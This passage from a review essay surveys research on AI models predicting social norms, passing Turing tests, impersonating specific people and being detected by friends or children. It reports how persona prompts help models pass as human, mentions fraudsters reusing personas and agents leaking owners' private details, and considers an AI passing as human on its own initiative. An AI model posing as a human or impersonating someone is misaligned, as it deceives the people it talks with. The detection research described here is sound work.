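The dispute matters for passing as an insider mainly because it predicts where models will fail. Shallow cues work well in situations that resemble many others in print, as most situations in a group do. They mislead when one unmentioned detail changes what a familiar situation means, as when the petrol story changes the meaning of Marek's remark about the train.

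### What people find acceptable

Models are very good at judging what people in general think. *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) reported that three chatbots had beaten people at picking the most effective response to awkward situations. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) made a much more detailed comparison. It combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 places to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. The study also had 555 American participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving about 40 ratings per scenario.

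OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings with an average error of 0.68 points, closer than any of the 555 people came with their own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each came closer than at least 96 percent of the people, even after the researchers rounded the models' answers to whole numbers like those the people had given. All four models date from 2025, so models from late 2026 may do better.

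The comparison was not quite fair, because the people gave their own opinions while the models predicted an average. The same research group corrected this in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People tended to call things simply right or wrong even when asked to estimate what everyone else thought.

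The models tended to make the same mistakes. Americans rated reading in church at 6.4, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7, and the Claude and Gemini models' predictions were also too low. These models may have interpreted "reading" as reading a novel, while the people probably thought of hymn books and scripture. All four models predicted much lower ratings for mumbling in a cinema than Americans gave. This may be because "mumble" is usually a criticism, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The models also overestimated Americans' acceptance of kissing there, perhaps because couples in films and novels do it so often. Strimling and colleagues offer these explanations as guesses.

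In the follow-up, averaging several people's estimates made them much more accurate, because each person made different errors. Averaging several models' estimates hardly helped, because the models shared errors. If one operator ran a dozen AI personas in a forum, the personas would probably all misjudge the same things, even if their models came from different companies.

### Ninety societies

The scenarios in the American test range from fighting at a job interview to listening to music in one's own room, so a model that knows roughly how they rank will score well without knowing anything peculiar to the United States. To test whether models know how populations differ, researchers have to ask about the same behaviour in different populations.

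*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models on 150 scenarios that 25,422 people in 90 societies had rated. The models estimated each society's average rating for every scenario. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and the other three in early 2026, so all are somewhat older than the leading models of late 2026. For each scenario, the researchers measured how widely a model's estimates varied between societies, as a share of the real variation. They also measured how well the estimates distinguished more tolerant societies from less tolerant ones, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

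| Model | Estimated variation between societies, as a share of the real variation | Average correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half, and were poor at judging which societies disapproved more of a given behaviour. GPT-5.4 did no better than its predecessor, but it answered without reasoning first, as Claude Opus 4.6 probably did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned before answering, had higher correlations. Because of this difference in reasoning, Eriksson and colleagues warn against ranking the models.

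In general, the models did best on behaviour that people object to as vulgar. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour. This explanation is provisional because it rests on only 15 kinds of behaviour, but it fits how people write about rules. Travel guides, for example, warn visitors about kissing in public, but few discuss when it is all right to talk on a bus.

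Asking the models in the local language helped only modestly. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced the difference between their answers, in English or in Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest, or in one case second closest, to their own predictions for the United States, but not especially close to Americans' actual answers.

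About 70 percent of the survey's participants were students, and the samples did not represent whole countries. But GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about students.

Two other studies suggest that the errors are worse outside the West. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, compared models' estimates of moral values in 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped others, especially those in the Middle East. Gohari Sadr and colleagues (2025) studied taarof, a Persian ritual of offers and refusals in which the right response is often the opposite of the direct one. A guest, for example, may have to decline food before accepting it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, a standard measure rated 84.5 percent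 of one set of a model's responses as polite, but only 41.7 percent were right by Persian custom.

The Western advantage is less clear for everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues also found smaller errors for more developed societies, but most of that difference disappeared once they accounted for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

### From the average to one group

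Suppose half of a forum's members rate swearing at 3 on the American scale and the other half rate it at 7, so the average is 5. Measured against that average, a model that predicts 5 makes no error and every member is off by 2. The model "outperforms" all of them, even though no member rates swearing at 5. If the two halves split into separate forums, a newcomer who follows the average will swear too much for one and too little for the other.

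Members of a culture seem to know how much they disagree. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) compared people's judgements with models' in situations set in different countries. People agreed less about situations in their own country than about those set elsewhere. A culture looks more uniform to outsiders than to its members, and the models in the Wavelength study resembled outsiders in that their guesses bunched together.

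Knowing a group's rules also means knowing who enforces them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "metanorms" for expectations about who will punish a breach and how. Among Dan's friends, for example, one person may always object to a cruel joke while the others wait for her to do it, which a national survey could not show.

Claim 2 therefore holds fairly well for rules that a large population shares and writes about. A strong model can predict roughly what Americans think of crying on a bus, and can usually identify a hint about a problem as a request for help. It is less reliable with compliments that are really complaints, and with habits too ordinary for anyone to have described. The 90-society results come closest here to testing whether models can adjust to a particular group, and the models moved less than half as far from the average as they should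 have. A forum of fifty people has produced far less text than a country, so a model that relies on its training alone will probably adjust even less to the forum.

Giving the model the forum's archive might change that. None of these studies tried it, but the experiment would be simple. Researchers could ask 40 regulars to rate a few dozen things a member might do, then compare those ratings with a model's predictions before and after it reads the archive. If the model predicted well after reading, that would be enough for an impostor with a copy of the archive, even if its earlier predictions were poor.

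## Passing as human among strangers

A model can show some knowledge of people by predicting how Americans feel about crying on a bus, without having to talk to anyone. Claim 3 of the worry is that a model can use such knowledge in a live conversation with someone who may already be suspicious. Researchers have mostly tested the easiest form of this, in which strangers type to each other for a few minutes and one of them has to judge who is human.

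*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 online game called Human or Not, in which more than 1.5 million people held over ten million two-minute chats in the first month. Players correctly guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot 68 percent of the time, but only 60 percent of the time when it was a bot. In a smaller experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person 54 percent of the time and recognized real people 67 percent of the time. In a repeat with students, the newer GPT-4o was judged human 77 percent of the time and real people 71 percent. Both models are several generations older than those of late 2026.

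In these tests each judge talked to one partner at a time, so a judge could call every partner human, or none of them. Turing's version prevents this by making the judge decide which of two partners is a person and which is a machine.

### Two chats side by side

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) used Turing's arrangement. The judge chatted with a person and a machine in two windows on the same screen, and both tried to seem human. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant was the judge in half their rounds and the person being judged in the other half. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 rounds, which were typically eight messages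 long.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025 and the other two language models in 2024, so all three are well behind the leading models of late 2026. ELIZA was a check that the judges were trying, because judges who guessed at random would have picked it as the human half the time.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The shorter set told the model it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The longer set, a persona prompt, also gave it a human character and manner to adopt. Both sets gave the model a little of the human players' common ground by including some recent news and facts the players shared, such as the pay for the study or the psychology courses on offer.

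The win rate is the share of rounds in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Win rate, Prolific participants | Win rate, students | Win rate, overall | Judges' sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 76% | 69% | 73% | −0.86 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 65% | 45% | 56% | −0.22 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 47% | 26% | 38% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.5 without | 42% | 28% | 36% | 0.53 |
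| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o without | 25% | 17% | 21% | 1.11 |

The last column follows from the overall win rates. When a judge has to choose between two candidates and favours neither window, sensitivity and accuracy are related by

share of correct choices = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ reverses z, turning a point on the bell curve back into a proportion. Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt were right 27 percent of the time, which gives a d′ of −0.86. That is almost as far from zero as the 0.937 that blind judges scored against sighted people pretending to be blind, but in the wrong direction.

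People who can't tell two things apart score about zero, so these judges did notice a difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but they misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each candidate with their own idea of how humans and machines talk, and a machine can fit a judge's idea of a human better than an actual human does. They add that the people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also had a character to play. Several judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI system.

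### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61 percent of rounds, on topics such as the other party's day or job. In half of rounds, they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They asked directly whether the other party was human in 19 percent, and tested knowledge or reasoning, the sort of questioning Turing had imagined, in only 12 percent.

Judges were worst at telling the model from a human when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love, so they have plenty to draw on. Judges did best when they said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense, or tried a well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions. However, few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges regardless of the tactic.

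Judges most often explained their choices by citing writing style (27 percent) or how the conversation flowed (23 percent). Many could only say that one of the two felt right. They were most accurate when they relied on how directly someone answered a question, or on someone not knowing something any AI system would know.

Ignorance counts as evidence of being human when a judge is deciding between a person and a machine, but it usually counts against someone trying to pass as a member of a group, as it would have against Collins among the physicists. A pretender has to share both the members' knowledge and their gaps in knowledge. Five minutes of small talk with a stranger hardly tests for both.

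Neither age, knowledge of language models, nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted who judged well. But the students judged better than the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students' common ground may have helped, since a student can check whether the other person knows the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

The results only weakly support the idea that common ground helped the students. Students did better with all but one of the questioning strategies, including those that had nothing to do with the campus. They were also better at spotting ELIZA, which judges can do without any shared knowledge. Perhaps the students were more attentive, or more of them asked logic and mathematics questions, or students seemed more convincingly human to each other. To isolate the effect of common ground, researchers need judges who know the person they are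 talking to, such as friends or classmates. The students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human in 69 percent of rounds.

### More time

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which 205 people from Prolific had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5, which is now over a year old. With persona prompts, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its rounds and LLaMa won 56 percent, while ELIZA fell to 17 percent.

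The difference between GPT-4.5's 76 percent and GPT-5's 59 percent, with the same kind of judges, could come from the change of model, the extra time, or both. LLaMa allows a cleaner comparison because it was tested at both lengths. Its win rate fell from 65 to 56 percent, but with about 150 rounds in each study, that drop could be chance. In the five-minute studies, judges also did better against LLaMa in rounds that lasted longer. Extra time may help a little, but fifteen minutes did not make the judges reliable.

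Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got almost the opposite result. They also made judges choose between a person and a machine, set no time limit, and used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. Thirty-six of the 37 judges identified the machine. The sample was small, but the true rate of correct identification is probably at least 85 percent.

The lack of a time limit probably doesn't explain why judges caught GPT-4-Turbo. Half of the judges who faced it finished within about twelve minutes, less time than Jones and Bergen's judges spent talking to GPT-5, and those who took longer were no more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its instructions differed from Jones and Bergen's. Instructions can make a large difference, since the persona prompt alone doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. GPT-4o, which had no persona prompt, lost to the human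 in almost four rounds out of five.

The two experiments don't really contradict each other, because they tested different models with different instructions. Judges easily caught the older model, but not the newer one, which had been given a well-chosen character. Neither experiment provides much evidence about how an expert judge with an hour to question the models of late 2026 would do.

### Working out what it takes

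Ben Bergen concluded from the rounds without a persona prompt that models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take" (UC San Diego, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*). In those rounds GPT-4.5 lost almost two times in three, even though it had the same information as its opponents, including that it was in a Turing test. It did better once somebody else chose a character for it. GPT-4o had needed similar help with irony when Sato and colleagues tested it.

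Without a persona prompt, the two models clearly failed only against the students. In the Prolific rounds, GPT-4.5 won 42 percent and LLaMa 47 percent, and neither figure was significantly below half. There were only about 70 of these rounds with each model, so a real weakness could have gone undetected.

It is unclear whether Bergen's distinction still holds in late 2026. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-5 only the persona prompt, so their evidence about unaided models comes from 2024 and early 2025. Choosing a believable character is partly a planning problem, and newer models plan much better. They can also reason at length before sending a first message. But developers still tune models to be helpful assistants, and little in training pushes a model to learn how its own habits come across to strangers. Repeating the test with the shorter instructions and a current model would largely settle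 the question.

The answer hardly matters to a fraudster, because a person can choose the character once and reuse it in thousands of conversations. Jones and Bergen also point out that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, which would then need no prompt. Bergen's distinction matters most for an AI system that tries to pass as human on its own initiative, without being told how.

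### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

Most members of an online group read far more than they write, so they mainly see a newcomer talking with other people. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested judges in that position. In the study, 109 students each read 50 of 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test in which each judge had one partner. The partner was human in half of the 500 transcripts.

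The people who held the conversations were right 64.8 percent of the time, while the readers were right 48.6 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Readers judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human in 78 percent of its transcripts, but judged real humans to be human in only 58 percent of theirs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were even less accurate as judges, at 31 and 36 percent. All the models are now more than three years old.

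Some of the gap may come from motivation, since the live judges had volunteered through social media and the readers were students earning course credit. But low motivation alone would probably have made the readers worse at recognising everything, and they fell behind only on the language models. They recognised humans and ELIZA about as well as the live judges did.

Someone reading a transcript is limited to the questions the live judge asked. If the judge spent five minutes on the weather, the transcript may contain nothing that would identify a machine. The reader also can't follow up an odd answer or notice that a long reply arrived suspiciously fast. Readers were less accurate on longer transcripts, probably because live judges could stop early when they were sure, so the short conversations tended to be more revealing.

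Readers in a real forum also have some advantages that they wouldn't get from a transcript of a single chat with a stranger. They can take their time, go back over months of posts, and compare what someone said in March with what they said in June.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whole discussions. They took real Reddit threads and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, replace every comment. The copies kept the original post, the number of comments, who replied to whom, and the rough length of each comment. The researchers told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no individual characters. The 203 participants saw real and artificial threads side by side and chose the ones they thought were real.

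Judges were right 61 percent of the time overall, 66 percent for GPT-4o and 56 percent for Llama. Bouleimen and colleagues count this as a pass for the models, citing Turing's figure of 30 percent of judges fooled. Both models fell short of the standard Jones and Bergen use, which requires a machine to fool judges half the time, though Llama came close. Judges did best on threads with eight comments and were close to guessing at sixteen, perhaps because they had stopped reading carefully.

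GPT-4o was tested without a persona prompt in both this experiment and Jones and Bergen's. Judges here picked its threads over real ones 34 percent of the time, while Jones and Bergen's judges, who could question it, picked it over a person 21 percent of the time. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the lower rate under questioning fits what Rathi and colleagues found.

An earlier experiment, which Bouleimen and colleagues describe, shows how much such scores depend on the humans in the comparison. Park and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write forum discussions, and judges identified them 59 percent of the time, no better than judges later did with far stronger models. But the "human" discussions were also imitations, written by paid workers posing as Reddit users.

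A thread written entirely by models also leaves out the hardest part of joining a group, which is dealing with other people's reactions. Nobody in it is annoyed by a comment, changes the subject or ignores the newcomer. The judges learn whether the thread looks like Reddit, but not how well the model would handle such reactions.

### A room of four

People did react to the models in TuringHotel, an experiment that Di Maio and colleagues published in March 2026. The researchers put 17 people and 19 AI agents into chat rooms in groups of four, for three minutes with no set topic. Nobody knew how many of the others were human. Afterwards everyone, including the agents, had to say which of the others were human. The agents ran on four small open models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, which were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

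Di Maio and colleagues report that the people were 72 percent accurate. They say an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which would put 72 percent far above the one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly. But they also report that only half of the participants whom people marked as human were human, which would be strange if 72 percent of answers had been fully correct. The scores make more sense if the researchers scored the judgment about each participant separately.

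The judges' 72 percent accuracy was about what they would have achieved by calling every participant a machine. They correctly identified 66 percent of the humans, but for every human they identified, they also mistook one machine for a human. Their total errors, humans missed plus machines mistaken for humans, therefore equalled the number of humans. Since 28 percent of their judgements were wrong, about 28 percent of the participants they judged must have been human and the other 72 percent machines.

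The human participants did have some skill, though, accepting 66 percent of the humans and about 25 percent of the machines (a d′ of around 1.1). In a three-minute group chat, they could tell small models from humans about as well as Jones and Bergen's judges could spot ELIZA. This estimate is rough because there were 17 people, most of whom worked in computing, and the scoring rule remains unclear. The agents did much worse, at 47 percent.

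In a group chat, participants must decide whether to speak, which the other tests don't require. In Jones and Bergen's game, the judge writes first and the machine replies. In TuringHotel's rooms of four, each agent sent about three and a half times as many messages as each human. Some of that difference may come from the software that ran the agents rather than the models. Still, the people in these rooms mostly let others talk, and knowing when to stay silent is part of what members of a group know.

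### How models' writing differs from people's

The people in TuringHotel wrote 5.3 words per message on average, and the agents wrote more than three times as many. One model, a version of Llama, wrote messages about twice as long as the other models. The people also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the agents. But message lengths overlapped considerably, and judges did about as well against the other models as against Llama, so length can't have been the only thing they noticed.

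The Collective Turing Test largely removed length as a clue, because each artificial comment had about as many words as the one it replaced. Some judges still called the artificial comments too long. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the models may have said less in the same number of words. If so, comments seem wordy partly because they explain what their readers already know.

When the 58 most accurate judges explained their decisions, more than four in five mentioned style, describing the artificial threads as formal and polite, with little slang, sarcasm or swearing. About half mentioned content. Nearly a fifth thought the commenters agreed with each other too much or lacked personality, and an eighth noted the absence of the personal stories and real opinions usual in ordinary threads. These are the judges' own accounts, and people who are good at a task often can't explain how they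 do it.

Uniformity may matter more in a group than in a single chat. A thread in which everybody is agreeable looks odd, even though one agreeable commenter doesn't, because most real groups include somebody who objects. Bouleimen and colleagues cite research showing that models' text varies less than people's, as models' guesses did in Wavelength. If an operator filled a forum with personas run on the same model, readers might notice how alike they were before noticing anything wrong with any one of them.

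Software also detects differences between models' writing and people's. Pagan and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Bouleimen and colleagues, compared models' replies on social media with those of ordinary users and found differences in emotion and style. Further training on users' replies reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. By default, models' replies are a good deal more polished than ordinary users' replies.

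None of these experiments compared dialects. The Reddit threads were in a kind of English that makes up much of the training data, so they should be among the easiest for a model to imitate. A dialect that developers' filters have partly removed from the data should be harder. Slang is a different problem because it changes quickly. It is unclear from the judges' comments whether the models didn't know the slang or knew it but used more polite language.

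### Whether agents settle in

Newcomers to the beer-rating sites picked up the current language within months. Researchers have studied social networks made up entirely of AI agents to see whether the agents do something similar.

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied AI agents on a social network called Chirper. Between April 2023 and May 2024, about 32,000 agents wrote 7 million English posts. Most started with a backstory, a short description of who they were supposed to be, and each had a memory of its own past activity. They decided for themselves what to post, whom to follow and what to like. They ran on models that are now at least two and a half years old.

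Over time the agents' posts became less like their backstories and more like the posts of the agents they were connected to. Hashemi and Macy converted posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and found that the similarity between connected agents grew about sixfold in a year. Agents tended from the start to follow others like themselves, but that doesn't explain why they grew more alike afterwards. The same thing happened among 4,805 agents that had no backstory.

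Meanwhile their writing became easier to recognise as a machine's, according to detection software that Hashemi and Macy ran on a sample of posts from each day. The agents were becoming more like their neighbours, which were also agents, with favourite topics such as AI rights and whether the world is a simulation. Hashemi and Macy stress that their results do not establish why this happened. For example, any change in the models behind the site during that year could also have affected the writing.

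Moltbook, a Reddit-style network for AI agents, grew to more than two million agents within weeks in early 2026. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) reports that other researchers who studied the site found strong inertia, with agents carrying on much as they had begun and hardly adapting to each other. This contrasts with the drift seen on Chirper over a year, but the two sites differ in their models, their software and how long researchers watched, and a few weeks may be too short for that kind of drift.

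Priyanshu and colleagues' own experiment suggests that agents can follow a group's example without lasting change. They built a simulated version of Moltbook with 2,533 agents running on GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, all from 2025. Each agent carried private details about an invented human owner, such as health problems and debts. Over 25 simulated days, an agent was several times more likely to reveal such details after another agent had just done so, though the paper gives the figure as eight times in one place and 5.1 in another. Some of this may reflect the subject of a thread, since a discussion about illness could prompt every agent to mention its owner's health problems.

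How often agents disclosed information also varied about tenfold between forums. The agents were evidently responding to the conversation. Matching how much others confide is one of the most common unwritten social rules, so this responsiveness is useful for fitting in as a newcomer.

The same responsiveness is a liability for anyone with something to hide. Priyanshu and colleagues explicitly told some agents to protect their owners' privacy, then placed them among posts that made disclosure seem normal. More than a third still leaked private information. An AI persona in a support group would face the same problem as an undercover officer there, hearing confessions every week and having to remember what to leave out of its own. However, the simulation tested only whether agents gave away facts about their owners, not whether they would admit to being machines.

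## Passing among people who share a history

Jones and Bergen's students, who shared a campus, judged more accurately than people recruited online, but they were still questioning strangers. Someone who knows Marek has an easier job, because they only have to decide whether the messages sound like his, and they may have years of real ones to compare them with. Since 2025, four studies have had language models imitate particular people in front of friends, relatives or, in one case, other children at a summer camp.

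### Strangers and friends read the same replies

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used about ten years of one volunteer's private messages, 72,652 in all. The volunteer also answered 60 questions. Half were everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen lately, and half asked for opinions, such as whether facts matter more than opinions in the news. Five systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model far behind those of late 2026, answered the same questions in the volunteer's place. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years then ranked the replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Five strangers did the same with only a short profile to guide them.

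The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation, and the difference from the best imitation was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The strangers preferred the best imitation to the real reply.

The two groups also liked different imitations. The strangers' favourite could look up the volunteer's old messages but had not been trained on them. The friends preferred the versions trained on the messages and ranked the untrained ones lowest. Asked about big cities and small ones, the volunteer chose big cities in two short sentences. The strangers' favourite leaned towards big cities but added that it sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A stranger may find that balanced answer perfectly human, but a friend knows that the volunteer doesn't hedge, so a trait that convinces strangers may count against a model with friends.

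The study was small, with one volunteer and twelve judges. Its significance tests treat every ranking as independent evidence, although the same few people made all of them. The judges also read single replies, so they could not follow up on an odd one.

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pass as a particular person to judges who knew that person. The models imitated 12 people, and the judges were 114 of their friends, relatives and acquaintances. Each judge had three-minute chats with either the person they knew or a model imitating that person, and knew it could be either. Some chats had a general topic, such as pineapple on pizza, and others a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. Afterwards the judges rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

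| Chat partner | Judged human | Judges' sensitivity (d′) | Average rating, general topics | Average rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 71% | – | 4.39 | 5.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the person's messages, with a memory | 44% | 0.68 | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The same, without a memory | 42% | 0.74 | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a memory | 25% | 1.21 | 2.79 | 3.06 |
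| o1, with a memory | 13% | 1.69 | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| GPT-4o, with a memory | 5% | 2.15 | 2.33 | 1.82 |

The sensitivity column is calculated from the pass rates with the formula for judges who see one partner at a time. All four models date from 2024, several generations ago. Llama was by far the smallest, but it did best because the researchers had trained it further on each person's messages. The others had only a sample chat to copy, and their replies tended to be too polished and enthusiastic.

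A judge with a d′ of 0.68 and no bias would be right about 63 percent of the time, which is poor for someone who knows the person. The judges' suspicion also led them to mistake the real person for a machine in nearly three chats out of ten.

Being close to the person did not reliably help judges, and in a test conducted in text, the shared history that matters is mostly texting. Judges who texted the person often or had more experience with AI did better. Some friends and siblings who rarely texted struggled, evidently because knowing someone in person does not teach you how they type.

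### When nobody may mention the past

Friends may also be worse at recognising each other's writing than they expect. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this with a version of Turing's test called the Personal Imitation Game. Three friends enter a chat room. One plays himself, another pretends to be him, and the third has up to ten minutes to work out which is which. Meanwhile, they have to plan something together, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper.

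Ten groups played three rounds each, without any AI. The judges picked the right friend in 17 of the 30 rounds, or 57 percent, which could easily happen by guessing (p = 0.58). They were fairly sure of themselves even when wrong, with an average confidence of 72 percent.

The rules barred personal questions unrelated to the topic. Wellyanto and colleagues give the example of asking what someone gave you for your last birthday, which would decide the game immediately. Judges therefore had to rely mostly on manner, and most groups mentioned word choice, typing habits, and how organised or outgoing somebody seemed. These friends could not reliably tell each other apart by manner alone. Collins's physicists were in a similar position, since nobody asked him what his supervisor wore.

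The judges were wrong in all three rounds in the closest group but right in every round in the next two closest. Close friends are better judges but also better mimics, and ten groups are too few to show which effect is stronger.

The researchers then built a system to impersonate the lead author. It ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model several generations behind those of late 2026, and could draw on 434,085 messages from his conversations, an autobiography he had written, a personality test and a description of his writing style. The judges were 20 of his friends and colleagues, all men, who had known him for an average of about six and a half years. Nobody told them an AI system was involved.

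In ten rounds, the judges chose between the system and a friend pretending to be the author, and they picked the system seven times. In another 20 rounds, they chose between the system and the author himself, and they picked the author 13 times. Neither result differs reliably from chance (p = 0.34 and p = 0.26).

With 13 correct choices in 20, the judges' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent. If it is 65 percent, a study would need about 85 independent rounds to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the judges do better than guessing. The design favoured the system because the author had to keep up two chats at once, while each copy of the system had only one. It also favoured the judges, who had all read the system's messages in an earlier round.

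The result at least agrees with IMPersona. In a choice between two candidates, 65 percent correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.54, not far from the 0.68 for the best model in IMPersona. Both figures suggest that people who know the target have a small advantage over a 2024 model.

### Overdoing it

The friends who faulted the author's impersonator often recognised the style but thought it was overdone, with too many emoji and the same slangy greeting three times in one chat. One noticed that the system used "let's gooooo" early in a conversation, whereas the author usually saves it for the end. Another called the system incompetent and got no reaction, though the real author would have hit back.

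The system had a description of the author's habits, but a description can easily leave out how often he does each thing and what prompts it. Friends would find this part of a person's manner the hardest to write down, much as none of Dan's friends could write a rule for when a joke has gone stale. The message archive contains that information, but a model has to infer it from thousands of examples.

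Newer models have not clearly solved this. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and GPT 5.2, all of them now behind the leading models. For each of 100 Amazon reviewers, the models received samples of the person's reviews and had to write in the same style. Most of the models had trouble matching their targets, as measured by software that compares writing styles. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but largely by reusing whole sentences and phrases from the samples, far more than the reviewers reused their own. A friend would probably notice the copying sooner than the software did. However, the researchers did not train the models on anyone's writing, and training made the difference for Shi and colleagues.

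Current models are very good at recognising individual style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models of late 2026, could name the account behind 69 percent of comments by very active Reddit users. It was given only one comment and no samples for comparison, so it must have learned these people's styles in training. This doesn't prove that the model could pass as one of those users, since many people can recognise a voice they couldn't imitate. But none of the four studies used a model nearly as strong, so their pass rates are a poor guide to what such a model could do now. Someone who writes only in private chats is safer from this kind of recognition, because their messages are less likely to be in the training data.

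### What colour is the wall?

Children at an American summer camp found a better way to detect AI impostors than judging their style. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle schoolers played DoppelBot, a game in which a small team chats under code names with an equal number of AI copies of its own members. After each 100-second round, the children vote on whom to throw out. The copies ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model far weaker than the models of late 2026.

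On the first day, the copies had little more than each child's name, school grade, hobby and favourite animal. For the second day, the children filled in worksheets about their slang and what they talk about most. The copies became more like the children on all four of the researchers' measures of similarity, but the share of votes that correctly named a copy rose from 79.3 to 86.7 percent. That rise could be chance (p = 0.10), although a separate analysis of 215 individual votes found a significant difference between the days.

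The children had changed what they talked about. Random chatter fell from 38 percent of the analysed messages on the first day to 9 percent on the second. The share that coordinated votes roughly doubled, to 24 percent, and the share that relied on something a copy couldn't know rose from 3 to 15 percent. One child typed "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Everyone in the room could see the wall, and could see that the others saw it too, which makes it a shared basis in Lewis's sense. When the same child asked how many people were in the chat, a copy answered six, but the children knew that only three of the players were people.

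The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the children's skill at spotting the copies. In a game with three children and three copies, three of the five other players are copies, so a child who votes at random is right 60 percent of the time. Each child could also easily recognise the copy claiming to be them, and a vote for it counted as correct. When the team coordinated, one child's good guess could become several correct votes. The children knew from the start that half the players were machines, and after a day's practice they knew how these machines talked.

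Some of the participants had also never met before, so DoppelBot shows how quickly people learn to make use of the room they are in, but it provides less evidence about shared history.

One pupil's explanation does apply to old friends. The child said that the copies talked about everything the children had told them and nothing else, whereas a real friend is "probably not going to tell you that because you already know that." People leave out what they both know, but a copy working from a list of facts tends to state them, and each true fact it states makes it seem less like a friend. Shi and colleagues also noticed that their models sometimes inserted remembered details into conversations where they didn't fit. Marek only said that he would get the train, but an impostor who had found out about the petrol would be tempted to tell the story.

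### With the group's messages to hand

A question about shared history tests identity well when the real person can usually answer it and an impostor usually can't. The weight of a correct answer is

P(correct | real person) ÷ P(correct | impostor)

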